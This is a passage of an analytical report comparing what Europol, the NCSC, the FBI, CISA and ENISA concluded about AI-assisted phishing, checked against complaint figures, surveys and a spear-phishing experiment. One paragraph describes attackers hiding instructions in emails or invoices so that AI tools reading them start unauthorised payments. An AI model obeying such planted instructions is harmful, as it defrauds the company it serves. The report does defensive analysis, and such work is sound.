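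A passkey protects only the login. *FBI raises alarm over deceptive phishing campaign targeting prominent people* (Kapko, 2026) describes a campaign that began in late 2025, in which attackers trick victims into granting them long-term access to their accounts. In this kind of attack, known as consent phishing, the victim can log in to the real site with a passkey and then approve a request from the attacker's application.

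A passkey also doesn't stop the clerk from paying the invoice, so the company needs to check the request through another channel. The 2023 guide contains no advice on payments, since it deals with passwords and malware. CISA told election offices to confirm requests through a second channel before releasing sensitive information, and to agree on a changing passphrase. The FBI told people who receive a suspicious call to hang up, look up the organisation's number and call it. A clerk who calls the manager on a number from the company directory would likewise learn that the manager never wrote. Calling a number in the email or joining a video call set up by the forger would not work, because the forger controls both.

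The check has to apply to every change of bank details. If clerks call only when an email looks suspicious, the company still depends on them to spot forgeries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that clerks recognise 80 of 100 clumsy forgeries but only 40 of 100 fluent ones. Without a call-back rule, the company makes 20 false payments in the first case and 60 in the second. If the clerks call about every request they believe, and the call stops 19 out of 20 forgeries, the false payments fall to 1 and 3. The rule is equally effective against both kinds, although it has to catch more fluent forgeries because more of them get past the clerks. A clerk may still be persuaded not to call, for example by an email claiming that the manager is in a meeting, so the company has to make clear that nobody will be blamed for a late payment.

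Even if the NCSC is right that everyone will struggle to recognise phishing, companies can still protect their logins and payments. In its announcement of 5 December 2026, the FBI applied similar reasoning to companies that let AI tools read their incoming emails and invoices. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or invoice to make the tool take an unauthorised action. The FBI advises companies to build these systems so that they cannot start a payment without human validation. The employee who validates the payment is then in the same position as the clerk and should make the same phone call.

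## The agencies' judgements compared and checked against later figures

The agencies agree most about the quality of phishing messages and least about who sends them. The table gives their main positions. "Silent" means that an agency's assessments and warnings contain no judgement on the point.

| Agency | Volume | Quality | Barrier to entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europol | Significantly larger scale | More authentic, better personalised | Drastically lower |
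| NCSC | More attacks of all kinds (almost certain, 2024); social engineering on a larger scale (highly likely, 2026) | More effective, harder to detect (almost certain) | Novices gain most, from a low base |
| FBI | Faster writing, more people reached | More believable, fewer errors | Lower for foreign criminals; warnings silent on novices |
| CISA | Silent on phishing alone | Could improve spear-phishing | Silent on skill |

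All four agencies expect AI to make phishing messages more convincing, though the NCSC put the chance at 95% or more and CISA wrote only that it could happen. They differ more on whether AI will help beginners. Europol and the NCSC expect it to, while the FBI's warnings are about existing criminals. Police will have more phishers to catch if Europol and the NCSC are right, but if the FBI's description is complete, the same phishers will each send more messages.

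The four agencies' agreement is weaker evidence than four separate confirmations would be. All four judgements fit a single argument, that an LLM easily removes the mistakes that used to help people spot phishing, so more people will fall for it. Anyone who has used a chatbot can work that out without an intelligence source. The agencies also publish together. CISA and the NCSC both signed the Five Eyes statement of June 2026, and the FBI and CISA issued their October election alert jointly. Europol's and the FBI's casework and the NCSC's classified intelligence are the evidence most likely to be independent. The parts they have published support the claim that criminals use AI much more strongly than they support any claim about the results.

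### Complaints, surveys and phishing sites

Complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) fell, though they might be expected to rise if AI lets criminals reach many more people. The centre received more than 300,000 of these complaints in both 2021 and 2022. The last column is based on the figures since then in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

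| Year | Phishing and spoofing complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 298,878 | $18.7 million | $63 |
| 2024 | 193,407 | $70.0 million | $362 |
| 2025 | 191,561 | $215.8 million | $1,127 |

The centre received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds in 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026), so people had not simply stopped writing to it.

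Even so, the fall doesn't show that criminals sent fewer messages. A message becomes a complaint only if it gets past the spam filter and the recipient recognises the fraud and thinks it worth telling the FBI. Most people delete phishing emails. The FBI also gives each complaint only one crime type, so it may count a text message that draws someone into a fake investment as investment fraud rather than phishing.

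Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while the total fell by more than a third. It is very unlikely that criminals only began targeting older people in 2024. More probably, different people began to file complaints, or more of them gave their age, which is optional. Whatever caused this rise may also have caused part of the fall in the total.

The rise in losses looks like better evidence for the agencies' judgements, though it has more than one possible explanation. Much more convincing messages could account for the eighteenfold increase in the loss per complaint, but so could people no longer filing complaints about messages that cost them nothing. A few very large thefts can also shift a total of this size.

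The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey avoids part of the problem, because it asks a sample of organisations about the past year, including incidents they never reported. About 42% of businesses had experienced phishing in the 2024 survey and about 37% in 2025. In 2026 the figure was 38% for businesses and 25% for charities, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*. ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026) reports that the share of businesses with any kind of breach or attack was fairly steady at 43%. Phishing was therefore no more widespread among UK businesses in 2026 than in 2024. The survey is a poor guide to volume, however, because it counts a company once whether it noticed ten phishing emails or ten thousand, and it misses emails that nobody noticed.

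The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry coalition, counts fake websites instead of victims. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2025* (2025) shows the quarterly total rising 14%, from 877,536 in the second quarter of 2024 to 1,003,924 in the first quarter of 2025, which is still below the 1.07 million of late 2023. Between January and March 2025, the number of separate email campaigns fell from 35,279 to 23,550, while the number of sites ended slightly higher. Since one site can serve any number of emails, neither count measures messages sent. Still, if the work of writing emails had been what limited mass phishing, removing that limit should have produced a larger increase. The figures fit the view that addresses and sending equipment limit mass campaigns. They are a poor measure of spear-phishing, which could increase several times over and barely change these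 totals.

### ENISA's figure of 80%

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a much more dramatic number. Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) wrote in the summary of *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* that AI-supported phishing reportedly made up more than 80% of "observed social engineering activity worldwide" by early 2025. In the chapter on AI, they made the narrower claim that over 80% of the phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI "to some extent". The footnote to that claim cites KnowBe4, a company that sells security training and email protection.

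The original figure, 82.6%, comes from KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025). It refers to the phishing emails the company analysed, and KnowBe4 (2025) stated when it released the findings that the data came from its own product, KnowBe4 Defend. ENISA applied the figure to all identified phishing emails in its chapter, and to social engineering worldwide in the summary. Social engineering also includes phone calls, text messages and fake profiles, which a sample of emails cannot represent.

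Even for the emails, the figure is hard to interpret. IT Security Guru (2025) gives KnowBe4's wording as "some use of AI", which could cover anything from one corrected sentence to a fully automated campaign. The count depends on recognising AI use in a finished email, and in 2023 Europol considered the known detection tools very inaccurate. KnowBe4 also has an interest in a high number because it sells protection against such emails. In the same release, it reported that phishing emails had risen 17.3% compared with the previous six months, a figure likewise based on what its product detected.

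Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, found invented sources in two ENISA reports from October and November 2025. In one of them, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. ENISA admitted the errors and said it had used AI for minor editorial revisions. It later issued a revised version that corrected some of the links, as CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (2026) notes.

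These faults don't affect the 80% figure, since KnowBe4's report exists and contains the number. But ENISA claims far more in its summary than that source supports, and checking links would not have caught this. ENISA's log for the *Threat Landscape* records edits to the references in December 2025 and January 2026, but the sentence about phishing emails remains as Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* quoted it in October.

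### AI in victims' complaints

For 2025 the FBI counted, for the first time, the complaints that refer to AI. The shares below follow from its totals.

| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |

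Complaints that mention AI account for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in losses. Of that $893 million, investment fraud makes up $632 million and phishing only about $10 million.

SecureWorld's *AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", because victims often cannot tell that a criminal used AI. This reason is sound, and better LLMs give victims less reason to suspect one. The FBI reasons similarly about investment fraud. From the gap between the $632 million linked to AI and total losses of over $8 billion, it infers that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That follows only if AI was involved in much of the rest, which the complaints cannot establish.

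The FBI's figure may include frauds in which the criminals didn't use AI, so it isn't a reliable minimum either. The FBI applies the label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A victim may blame AI for a fluent letter that a person wrote, or for a caller who was a good mimic. A complaint about a fake investment in an "AI trading robot" also refers to AI, even if the scheme used none. That may be one reason why investment fraud ranks so high, though the FBI also describes real uses of AI there, such as generated videos of celebrities and thousands of slightly different conversations with prospective victims.

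KnowBe4's 82.6% and the FBI's 0.4% both appear to measure AI's share of phishing, but they differ by a factor of about 200. KnowBe4's figure comes from the company's analysis of emails, and the FBI's comes from what victims happened to write down. The true share probably lies between the two, but that range covers almost every possible value.

### How convincing the messages are, and who uses AI

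Researchers can more easily test whether AI-written messages fool people, because they know how each one was written. Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 participants into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails and 54% for emails that human experts had written for each recipient. It was also 54% for emails from an AI tool that researched each recipient on the web and wrote the message unaided. When a person checked and improved the work of the same kind of tool, the rate was 56%.

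The AI and the human experts did equally well, and the large gap was between generic and personalised emails. Europol claimed in 2025 that AI had made social engineering more effective, and the click rates it cited match those for Heiding's generic and AI-written emails. If Europol took its figures from this study, it left out the human experts, who also reached 54%, and credited AI with an advantage that came from researching the victim.

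The match between AI and experts is also rough, because each group had only about 25 people. A result of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The gap between these emails and the generic ones is too wide to be explained by the small sample. After clicking, a victim still has to enter a password or make a payment for the attack to succeed. The models date from 2024 and current ones are much stronger, so the result is better evidence that AI had reached expert level by then than of what it can do now.

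The experiment supports the agencies' judgements about effort more than those about quality. An expert has to spend time on every target and the tool needs hardly any, so a criminal who could produce ten careful emails a day can now produce thousands. That would raise the volume of spear-phishing, the kind of phishing that complaints and website counts measure worst.

Most of the malicious users of generative AI that investigators and companies have identified are not beginners. Boutemeur and colleagues list groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea that used Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, mainly as research assistants, and a North Korean group that generated LinkedIn profiles. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud to organised enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. But this sample is biased, because analysts follow states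 and large gangs for years and rarely report on beginners who send a few dozen phishing emails.

Even a clear rise in the number of novice phishers would not confirm the NCSC's judgement that novices gain most from generative AI, because phishing kits help beginners too. Boutemeur and colleagues report that customers of one such service, Darcula, have imitated more than 200 organisations and targeted victims in over a hundred countries. The NCSC's judgement remains plausible, but nobody has published the data that would test it.

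### The NCSC's forecast after two years

The NCSC's January 2024 forecast covered the period to January 2026. Its analysts proposed a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as the sign to look for, but the agency's own incident counts show why this is a poor test.

The NCSC handled 429 incidents that needed its support in the year to August 2025, one fewer than the year before, according to Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* reports that 204 of these, up from 89 the year before, were "nationally significant", meaning they fell in the top three of the agency's six categories. In the year to August 2026, incidents needing support fell to 337 and nationally significant ones to 80, though reports to the agency rose from 1,727 to 1,831, Constantin writes.

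The NCSC's criterion would imply that attackers became much better at using AI in 2025 and worse at it in 2026, which is implausible. The most recent year also lies mostly outside the forecast period. More fundamentally, the forecast was about the difference AI makes compared with a world without it, whereas a count of incidents also reflects everything else that changed. One flaw in a widely used product can cause dozens of incidents in a month. Hostile governments may also become more active for political reasons. RUSI reports that the NCSC managed over 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that states were behind about 75% of them. A fall in incidents is also ambiguous, because better defences can hide a rise in attempts.

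The NCSC expected better phishing to encourage ransomware, but later figures are mixed. Ransomware complaints to the FBI rose from 2,825 in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. In the UK survey, the figure for ransomware fell from 3% in 2024 and 2025 to 1% in 2026, according to ITPro. Neither source gives a separate count of attacks that began with an AI-written email.

Constantin reports that, in the NCSC's 2026 review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, the exploitation of public-facing applications, the misuse of valid accounts or the exploitation of remote services. All four methods are older than ChatGPT. This fits the agencies' view that AI improves familiar attacks, but it would also fit if AI had contributed nothing. The combined figure doesn't give phishing's own share, which is hard to define because an attacker who misuses a valid account may have phished the password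 months earlier.

Phishing, which ENISA defines broadly enough to include malicious advertising, accounts for about 60% of the attempted intrusions in its data, and software flaws account for 21.3%. But only 27% of the phishing cases led to a known intrusion, against nearly 70% for flaws. Out of every 100 cases, about 16 were therefore known intrusions through phishing and 15 through flaws. The outcome of the remaining phishing cases is unknown, so phishing may well have caused more intrusions than flaws did, but its lead in known intrusions is far smaller than its 60% share of cases suggests.

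CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's institutions, saw a still smaller role for phishing in serious cases. It reports that software flaws caused seven of the nine significant incidents it handled in 2025, although voice phishing and deepfakes became more common. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* lists "significantly more scalable" AI-enabled social engineering among the trends the team expects. In March 2023, Europol had described that increase in scale as already possible.
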